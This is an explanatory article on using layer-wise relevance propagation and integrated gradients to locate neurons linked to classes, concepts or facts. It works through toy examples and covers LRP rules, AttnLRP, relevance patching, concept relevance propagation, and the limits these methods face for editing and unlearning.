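# Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients for locating where a neural network stores a class or concept

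## What it means for a network to store a class or concept

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG) are attribution methods for neural networks. They take one number that a network has computed, such as its score for the class "zebra", and divide it among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. Researchers designed both methods to show which pixels of an image or words of a text mattered for a decision. Many now use them for localization, which means identifying the neurons responsible for a class, concept or fact. This use assumes that the network stores the class, concept or fact in those neurons, and that changing them will change or delete it.

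Whether the assumption holds depends on what "keeps" means. A neuron can help produce an output without storing the information behind it, and this distinction is important for anyone who wants to remove that information.

### A small image classifier

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

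A toy classifier sorts photographs into zebras and horses. Pixel values pass through some layers to the last hidden layer, which has three neurons ("hidden" means neither input nor output). One weighted sum of those three activations gives the zebra score, another gives the horse score, and the classifier picks the label with the higher score. The table gives made-up numbers for two photographs.

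| Neuron | Activation, zebra photo | Activation, horse photo | Weight to the zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe neuron | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Constant neuron | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Idle neuron | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The zebra score for the zebra photo is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) + 3 × 0 = 2.5. For the horse photo it is −0.5. If the horse score is 1 for both photos, the network labels both correctly.

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. The gradient of the zebra score with respect to the stripe neuron's activation is 1.5. Training uses gradients of the network's error with respect to its weights, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient-based attribution also computes gradients, but it does so after training, with the weights fixed, and for a class score instead of an error.

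A class, such as "zebra", is a label with its own output in the network, while a concept, such as stripes, is a property that need not have one. A researcher looking for stripes therefore has to define them by example. The procedure in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations on photos of striped objects from its activations on random photos. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's dividing plane then represents the concept. Attribution methods work by dividing up a number, so a researcher can use the output directly for a class but has to construct a number for a concept.

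A fact links a subject, a relation and an object, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. In a language model, the closest equivalent to a class score for this fact is the probability of "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is".

### Feed-forward layers in a transformer

Most of the work on facts concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each position in the text has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each transformer layer adds its output, $F_\ell$, to the hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes this as $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, the attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. Each feed-forward neuron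 has two lists of weights, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming state $x$, through the activation $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by this activation and adds the result, $m_i v_i$, to the stream.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used this arithmetic in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* to argue that such layers work as a memory. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron, for example, responded to passages ending in a time range, such as "open seven days a week from 11:00 am to". Other results in the paper count against treating each neuron as a separate memory. A typical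 passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word that scored highest for the whole layer was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron in it.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless found small groups of feed-forward neurons that seem tied to single facts. According to *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), amplifying the activations of such a group raises the probability of "Dublin" in the sentence about Ireland. These neurons are called knowledge neurons, though the experiment alone does not support so strong a name.

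### Used, readable, stored

The toy classifier is enough to pull apart three claims about a neuron.

A neuron is *used* in producing an output if the output depends on its activation. The usual test is ablation, which means switching off part of the network, for instance by setting it to zero or its average, and seeing what changes. Setting the stripe neuron to zero lowers the zebra score from 2.5 to −0.5, and the network labels the zebra a horse.

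Information is *readable* from an activation if an observer could work it out from that number. Someone who saw only the idle neuron's activations, 3 for one photo and 0 for the other, could tell which animal had stripes. In practice, the observer is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. But the network doesn't use the information in the idle neuron. The neuron's weight to the zebra score is zero, so ablating it changes nothing.

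Information is *stored* in a set of weights if changing those weights removes it from the network. The stripe neuron is used and readable, but its weights don't meet this definition. Deleting them removes the zebra class from the output, but raising the idle neuron's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 then returns the zebra score to exactly 2.5 on the zebra photo and −0.5 on the horse photo. The network could still distinguish stripes from no stripes after the deletion, which had cut only one route to the output.

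Ablating the constant neuron raises the zebra score by half a point on every photograph, so the network uses it, but its activation is always the same and so carries no information about any photograph. Its outgoing weight may still store something learned, such as the rarity of zebras among the training photos. A network can also store something without using it on a particular input. If a neuron that promotes "Dublin" has zero activation on a sentence about tornadoes, it contributes nothing to the output there, but its weights are unchanged.

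The definition of "stored" doesn't fully settle what counts as removal. Anyone with enough zebra photos can teach the class to any network again, so no deletion is strictly final. Information counts as removed when recovering it takes about as much effort as learning it from scratch, but how close a method must come to that standard is partly a matter of convention.

In real networks, the activations from which a probe can best read a concept are not always the ones that affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. They compared probes with activation patching, which copies the activations at one position from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but patching those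 positions no longer affected the output. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image switched the output from 1 to 2.

That result comes from a single model on synthetic images, and it concerns whole positions rather than neurons, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The poor probe results also need careful interpretation. Researchers commonly use linear probes, and *Use and usability* (2026) notes that one standard decoder can miss information that a system carries in another format. The opposite mismatch, in which information is readable but unimportant, has wider support. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes earlier work on language models by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that a probe had identified and then measured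 behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not track how much the task depended on it.

Sun and colleagues found a real counterpart of the constant neuron in the residual stream rather than among feed-forward neurons. A few entries there have very large values that barely vary with the text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, cut its average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends heavily on these values, even though they carry almost no information about the particular input. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and found that this dependence is far from universal. On one set of texts, zeroing such values raised perplexity, a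 measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4.

A probe can read a class from a network that never learned it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on nine of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The network never gave the tenth label. They then froze its internal features and trained a probe on them with pictures of all ten classes, and the probe recognized the missing class 77.35% of the time. The network's weights can't hold anything learned from pictures of the missing class, but the features it had learned from the other nine happened to separate the tenth as well. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the probe recognized one missing class 46.40% of the time, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

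Ablation can also understate a part's role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which later parts of a language model partly made up for ablated attention components, by amounts that varied from input to input. A small drop after ablation can therefore mean either that the part did little or that other parts compensated for its loss.

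### From heatmaps to neurons

Attribution methods were first used to produce heatmaps. For an image that a network has labelled "boat", a heatmap marks in red the pixels that contributed most to the "boat" score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial on such techniques, expressly leaves aside the inner workings of networks and aims to relate their decisions to inputs that a person can look at.

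The calculation passes through the inner workings all the same. LRP starts from the output score and hands it down layer by layer, each neuron sharing its portion among the neurons that fed it. Under the conservation rule that Montavon and colleagues set out, the total stays the same at every level:

$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output score, $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, and $R_j$ and $R_k$ are the relevance of neurons in two successive hidden layers. Computing the relevance of the pixels also produces a relevance value for every hidden neuron, but a heatmap shows only the pixel values.

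Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference point to the actual input. It can also be applied to neurons by treating the activations at any layer as the input to the layers above. The method then adds up gradients with respect to those neurons instead of pixels.

For the toy classifier, cut at its last hidden layer, the simplest form of LRP gives the same scores as IG with a reference point of zero: 3 for the stripe neuron, −0.5 for the constant neuron and 0 for the idle neuron, which add up to the output score of 2.5. In deeper networks the two methods can disagree. The idle neuron scores 0 even though it was the neuron that brought the zebra class back. Both methods divide up an output, so they measure a kind of use, and neither a high nor a low score settles whether a neuron stores the class.

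### What people want the scores for

For some purposes, such as diagnosing faults in a network or pruning it, all that matters is what the network uses. A classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting an accidental pattern in its training data, and Montavon and colleagues single out medicine and self-driving cars as areas where one has to make sure that it relies on the right features. They cite a check that compares the total relevance inside the box around an object with the relevance of the background. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parts that contribute little. If a neuron contributes little on every realistic input, it can be removed, whatever information it carries.

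Localization looks promising because a few units can be nearly indispensable to a network for recognizing one class but matter little for the others. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports ablations in one layer of a scene-recognition network. The layer has 512 units, or channels, each a single filter applied across the whole image. Removing the 20 that mattered most for "ski resort" cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit likewise changes overall accuracy little but significantly reduces it for a few classes.

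Correcting a model or honouring a deletion request also requires editing, which means changing a trained network's weights so that a chosen behaviour changes and the rest stays the same. Replacing an outdated fact is one example. Increasing a knowledge neuron's activation while the model runs is not editing, because the weights don't change. An ablation becomes an edit when someone makes it permanent by setting the relevant weights to zero.

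Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it loses chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. Gao and colleagues trace the idea to privacy and the "right to be forgotten", and add that it can also repair models that learned from erroneous data. Chang and colleagues illustrate the privacy concern with GPT-2, which could reproduce private contact details word for word. The forget set contains the examples whose effect should be removed, and the retain set contains those on which behaviour should stay the same. To unlearn "zebra", one would put every zebra photo in the forget set and every horse photo in the retain set. Facts are harder to separate this way, because the same fact can appear in thousands of documents that also contain other information.

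The ideal result of unlearning is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) trains ten such networks, because randomness in training makes each slightly different, and uses the variation among them as its standard. It also proves that a network can match a retrained one on every output and still differ from it in the last hidden layer, so matching outputs cannot show what remains inside the network. Retraining is usually too expensive to do on request, so researchers look for shortcuts. *K-Bench* (2026) divides the shortcuts for language models into methods that update the weights and methods that filter or alter the computation while the model runs. Filtering leaves the weights, and whatever they store, unchanged. Updating the weights does not guarantee removal either. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language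 Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy on pretraining material that had supposedly been unlearned.

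## Scoring neurons with layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to explain the decisions of image classifiers. The score LRP gives a hidden neuron depends on the network, the input, and the rule the researcher chooses for sharing relevance between neurons.

### The backward pass

The researcher runs an input through the network and records every activation. They then pick one class, set the relevance of its output to the class score, and set the relevance of all other outputs to zero. From these values, they calculate relevance one layer at a time, back toward the input.

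Suppose neuron $j$ in one layer feeds neuron $k$ in the next. It contributes $a_j w_{jk}$ to the sum inside neuron $k$, where $a_j$ is its activation and $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them. The basic rule, LRP-0, gives neuron $j$ a share of neuron $k$'s relevance in proportion to that contribution:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

A neuron usually feeds many neurons in the layer above, so its own relevance is the total of the shares it receives from them:

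$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

For each neuron $k$, the fractions add up to one, so the total stays the same in every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation property to an electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without loss.

For example, three neurons with activations 3, 1 and 2 might feed a unit through weights 1, 2 and −1. Their contributions are 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 3. If the unit has a relevance of 3, the basic rule gives the three neurons scores of 3, 2 and −2. The third neuron's score is negative because its contribution lowered the unit's total. If the first neuron also feeds another unit and receives −1 from it, its total relevance is 3 − 1 = 2.

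In *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024) write each step from one layer to the layer below as multiplication by a matrix whose columns add up to one. The matrix entries depend on the neurons' activations, so every input has its own matrix, and a relevance score describes a neuron on one input only. A neuron with zero activation gets zero relevance, so LRP cannot find a neuron that is inactive on the chosen input, whatever its weights may store.

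### The basic rule is gradient times activation

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each neuron its activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The proof works down from the output, where the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1 and the relevance is the score. Suppose the formula holds for every neuron $k$ in some layer. If neuron $k$ is active, ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so the sum in the denominator of the basic rule equals $a_k$. The share passed to neuron $j$ is then

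$$\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\cdot a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}$$

An inactive neuron $k$ passes down no relevance and no gradient. By the chain rule, adding the shares over all active neurons $k$ gives $a_j$ times the gradient for neuron $j$, so the formula also holds one layer further down.

In such a network, then, LRP-0 adds nothing to a calculation that standard software already performs, and it has the same weakness, which is that a gradient can change abruptly when the input barely changes. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two positive inputs. LRP-0 assigns relevance of 2.1 and 0 when the inputs are 2.1 and 2, but 0 and 2.1 when they are 2 and 2.1. A small change in the inputs moves all the relevance from one to the other, and the same can happen to hidden neurons in a large network.

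Most real networks have biases, and a bias also gets a share of the relevance. If the worked unit has a bias of 1, its sum is 4. With its relevance still at 3, the three neurons get 2.25, 1.5 and −1.5, and the bias gets 0.75. A bias of −1 instead increases the magnitude of the neurons' shares, which become 4.5, 3 and −3, and the bias gets −1.5.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to handle the bias's share of the relevance. Bach and colleagues treated the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always one, which preserves the total relevance. The other two options are to leave the bias out of the calculation or to divide its share equally among the inputs, though an equal division gives some relevance even to inactive neurons. The first option is the most transparent, but biases are learned weights, so they may hold some of what the network learned,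 and a ranking of neurons will not include it.

### Other rules and other rankings

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the basic rule. The epsilon rule adds a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator, which prevents division by zero. With $z_k$ for the sum inside neuron $k$, it reads:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

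The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k$$

The alpha-beta rule shares relevance separately among the neurons that push the unit up and those that hold it down. With $c_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$, and $P_k$ and $N_k$ for the totals of the positive and the negative contributions to unit $k$, the rule is:

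$$R_j = \sum_k R_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{\max(0, c_{jk})}{P_k} - \beta\, \frac{\min(0, c_{jk})}{N_k} \right)$$

To conserve relevance, the two parameters must satisfy $\alpha - \beta = 1$, with $\beta \geq 0$. The table applies each rule to the unit from the worked example, without a bias.

| Rule | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
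| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 3 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | −3 | 3 |

Ranking the neurons from most positive to most negative gives the same order under every rule, but ranking them by absolute score does not. The third neuron then ties for second under the basic rule, is last under the gamma rule, and is second alone with alpha 2 and beta 1. With alpha 1 and beta 0 it scores zero, yet setting its activation to zero would raise the unit's sum from 3 to 5, so a neuron that scores zero under that rule can still have a considerable effect.

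The epsilon rule reduces all three scores by the same factor, so their order within one unit doesn't change. The order across a layer can change, because the rule removes a larger fraction of the relevance from units with small sums. With ε = 1, a unit whose sum is 3 passes on 75% of its relevance, while one whose sum is 30 passes on about 97%. In practice, ε is usually tiny and the loss is negligible.

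The less obvious rules are useful because they produce steadier scores. In the network that outputs the larger of two inputs, the rule with alpha 1 and beta 0 assigns scores of 1.1 and 1.0 to inputs of 2.1 and 2. Swapping the inputs swaps the scores, so each score changes by only 0.1. Montavon and colleagues also derive this rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point using its gradient there. They expand each neuron separately, a method called deep Taylor decomposition. The derivation assumes that biases are zero or negative and that a certain factor in each neuron's relevance stays roughly constant.

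Their practical advice is mostly empirical. Alpha 2 with beta 1 worked well for CaffeNet, an image classifier, while alpha 1 with beta 0 was more stable for the deeper GoogleNet. If neither gives satisfactory heatmaps, they suggest trying more rules and keeping the one whose top-ranked pixels reduce the class score fastest when removed. But this test selects a rule for ranking pixels, and a different rule could be best for ranking hidden neurons. Researchers have disputed whether LRP scores respond properly to a network's learned weights. Some variants contrast one class with others to make the scores more specific.

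Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues shorten the list of neurons in a different way. At each hidden layer, their method drops the lowest-scoring neurons that together hold a chosen proportion of the relevance. It then either scales up the remaining scores or recomputes the shares with the dropped neurons' activations set to zero. In their tests on images and genome sequences, this concentrated relevance on fewer features. Because the method itself causes part of this concentration, a short list from it is not evidence that the network relies on few neurons.

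### Attention, normalization and gates

The discussion so far covers only units that sum weighted inputs. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and rescale them, and the basic rule doesn't handle either operation well.

Early work avoided much of the problem by applying LRP to only part of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at a chosen layer to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons examined in most work on facts.

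AttnLRP extends the rules to the whole transformer. The simplest new rule covers activation functions such as GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Each function has one input and one output, so the input receives all of the output's relevance.

Attention is harder. At position $j$, an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors from the positions it can attend to:

$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$$

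Here $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of the value vector at position $i$, and $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight on that position. (These value vectors are separate from those of feed-forward neurons.) Both factors depend on the input. Gradient times activation counts such a product twice: if the factors are 2 and 3, it assigns 6 to each, although the product is only 6. AttnLRP gives half to each factor. For the attention weights, this leads to the rule

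$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

and the rule for the values has the same form, with the sum over $j$ instead of $p$.

The attention weights come from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores $x_i$ into positive weights $s_i$ that add up to one. If all $N$ scores are zero, each weight is still $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues treat this default output as a hidden bias, and their rule lets it absorb relevance:

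$$R_{x_i} = x_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

When every score is zero, no relevance passes further down. By design, this step breaks strict conservation among the inputs. Other researchers had forced the totals to match, but Achtibat and colleagues found that most such variants could become numerically unstable.

Normalization layers divide a hidden state by a measure of its overall size. Doubling every entry barely changes the result, so the gradient attributes almost no effect to the state as a whole. A Taylor expansion at the actual input assigns about 99% of the relevance to the bias term. Ali and colleagues proposed treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, so that relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues later showed that the same rule follows from a Taylor expansion around zero.

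Many newer transformers also have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply one set of activations by another. As before, giving both factors the full relevance would count it twice, so each receives half.

These repairs add little computing time. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes LRP for a transformer as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which one backward pass can compute. The same pass also computes the relevance of every hidden neuron. The documentation for the AttnLRP software, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), claims that users therefore know "exactly how important each neuron is" for a prediction, which is too strong because the score depends on the propagation rules.

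### How well the repaired scores hold up

Most of the evidence for AttnLRP concerns input tokens. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the tokens of a text step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the model's two confidence curves. A good ranking should produce a large gap. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93. Ali and colleagues' method, which holds the attention weights constant, scored 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18.

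*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the half-and-half rule, which can give the same inputs different relevance in two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose two networks compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, the rule gives the three factors relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the rule gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet removing any one factor has the same effect in both networks.

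They then trained a small attention model without softmax on images of handwritten digits and ran the same weights with the multiplications in both orders. The two sets of AttnLRP scores for the pixels correlated at only 0.79, and neither set correlated much with the effect of removing single pixels (0.07 and −0.07). The result doesn't carry over directly to standard attention, where the softmax fixes the order of operations, but it does mean that part of an AttnLRP score can reflect how someone programmed the network.

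You et al. also tested BERT, an older language model, on movie reviews. They removed one token at a time and compared the change in output with each method's scores. On short review sentences, scores from the method that holds attention weights constant had a correlation of 0.52 with the output changes, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. When they removed tokens cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short sentences and worse on the long reviews. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on how tokens are removed.

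*AttnLRP* supports its scoring of hidden neurons with a demonstration. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completes with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified neuron 3948 in layer 17 as relevant. The sentences that activated this neuron most were about cold, and its outgoing weights favoured words such as "freezing" and "skiing". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron with high relevance for a prompt about sugar, the model answered that ice bears live in "the candy store".

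This is good evidence that the two neurons can influence the output, but much weaker evidence that they store concepts. Amplifying a neuron strongly enough makes the words its outgoing weights promote more likely, and the demonstration doesn't show that switching off the cold neuron removes information about ice bears from the model.

### Relevance patching

A better check compares LRP scores with actual interventions on internal parts. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used activation patching for this, copying activations from one run into another. Exact patching needs a separate run for every part of the model. Attribution patching is a faster estimate that multiplies the change in a part's activation by a gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps that formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

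$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_\text{patch}) - n(x_\text{original})\big)^{\!\top} \rho_n$$

In this formula, $n(x)$ is the activation of part $n$ on input $x$, and LRP multiplies an activation by $\rho_n$ to get its relevance. RelP averages the result over many pairs of inputs. Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the model has.

The test used 100 pairs of prompts like "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The number to explain was the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The table shows how closely each estimate correlates with exact patching for some of the eight models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

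| Model | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

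RelP's improvement is often very large for feed-forward outputs. It is mostly small for attention outputs, except in GPT-2 large, and in GPT-2 small RelP does slightly worse on them than the plain gradient. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP beats attribution patching throughout but still agrees only moderately with exact patching. Its correlation with exact patching for the residual stream is 0.549 in Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.968 in GPT-2 small.

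Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic rule for all weighted sums, where it matches the gradient, and no special rule for attention. In the GPT-2 models, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only in holding the divisor in normalization layers constant and passing relevance straight through activation functions. Those two changes account for the whole gain. Attention outputs improved less, which is unsurprising because their estimates were already accurate in most models.

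These correlations are for the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer at a given position, so high agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the individual neurons inside it. In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the individual neurons in Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept only the neurons with high scores, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. Neurons chosen by RelP preserved more of it than neurons chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps.

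Recovering half of the behaviour still took about 1,500 neurons. Around 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of more specific features, recovered most of it. At least for this task, a short list of neurons would miss most of what the model uses, even with a good scoring method.

RelP also needs matched pairs of inputs and an output that can be reduced to one token. This suits a fact like the capital of Ireland. For a broad concept that appears in free-running text, it is less clear what the second prompt in the pair should be.

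### Concept relevance propagation

A relevance score measures how much a neuron contributed, but not what it responds to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to show what neurons in image classifiers respond to. The method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), scores each channel by summing its relevance over all positions in the image.

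CRP runs the ordinary backward pass down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one or more selected channels, and sets the rest to zero before continuing. For a set $\theta$ of selected channels, the share passed down is

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j & \text{if } j \text{ belongs to a channel in } \theta \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

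In the toy classifier, ordinary LRP passes down a relevance of 3 from the stripe neuron and −0.5 from the constant neuron, and the heatmap mixes the two. CRP restricted to the stripe neuron passes down only the 3, so the heatmap shows only the pixels through which that neuron supported "zebra".

Researchers usually find out what a channel responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images on which it has the most relevance for a given class. This matters when a channel responds strongly to something that the network then doesn't use. In one classifier, they found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys and would have looked redundant if judged by activation alone. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop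 computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but a great deal for "typewriter keyboard".

A version of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, relied partly on a watermark to recognize photos of safes. CRP traced the watermark to a group of channels, including channel 361. The researchers then edited the network by setting the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and found that the watermark contributed to the classification but did not determine it.

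Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which channel 361 had high relevance. Images in several of these classes, such as "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", contained similar watermarks. But the channel also helped the network recognize the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Deleting it would reduce the network's reliance on watermarks and would also harm recognition of classes where the channel detects real features. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest that correcting the network only for specific classes may be better.

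They also tested whether the explanations help people. Each group of 25 online participants saw one type of explanation and judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. Participants shown CRP with its example images were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. Those shown integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, at 53.7% and 49.7%. But CRP got the lowest ratings for clarity. The study measures how well people can read an explanation when they know which fault to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

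The same calculation can trace a channel's inputs. For one image, CRP adds up the relevance that flows from the chosen channel to each channel in the layer below. Channel 102 in one layer of VGG-16 seemed to respond to animals on branches. On a photo of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, its relevance flowed down to channels for horizontal wood, brown knobbly surfaces and bright feathers. Achtibat and colleagues note that different paths through the network can activate the same channel. A trace from one photo is therefore only a partial guide to what feeds the channel, and other paths could still activate it after the lower channels found in the trace are removed.

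## Scoring neurons with integrated gradients

In a ReLU network without biases, basic LRP scores depend on the slope of the output at a single point, and that slope can be zero even when the output depends on the neurons. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up slopes along a path instead.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the difference. Suppose that either neuron alone can switch the output fully on:

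$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$$

The output is 0 when both activations are 0, rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. On the input of interest, $h_1 = h_2 = 1$, so the sum is 2 and a slight change to either neuron doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is activation times gradient. Basic LRP assigns relevance only to the bias, because the output is a bias of 1 minus the value of a ReLU unit, and that value is 0, so no relevance reaches the two neurons.

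### The formula and why it uses a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG with a one-input version of this problem, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Their method starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

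where $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the distance that input $i$ travels.

The scores add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the output changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, and integrating each term separately gives the individual scores. The isolated kinks in a ReLU network don't affect the result.

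We can apply the formula to the two neurons by treating them as the inputs and starting from zero. Both activations then equal $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient for each neuron is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each neuron scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

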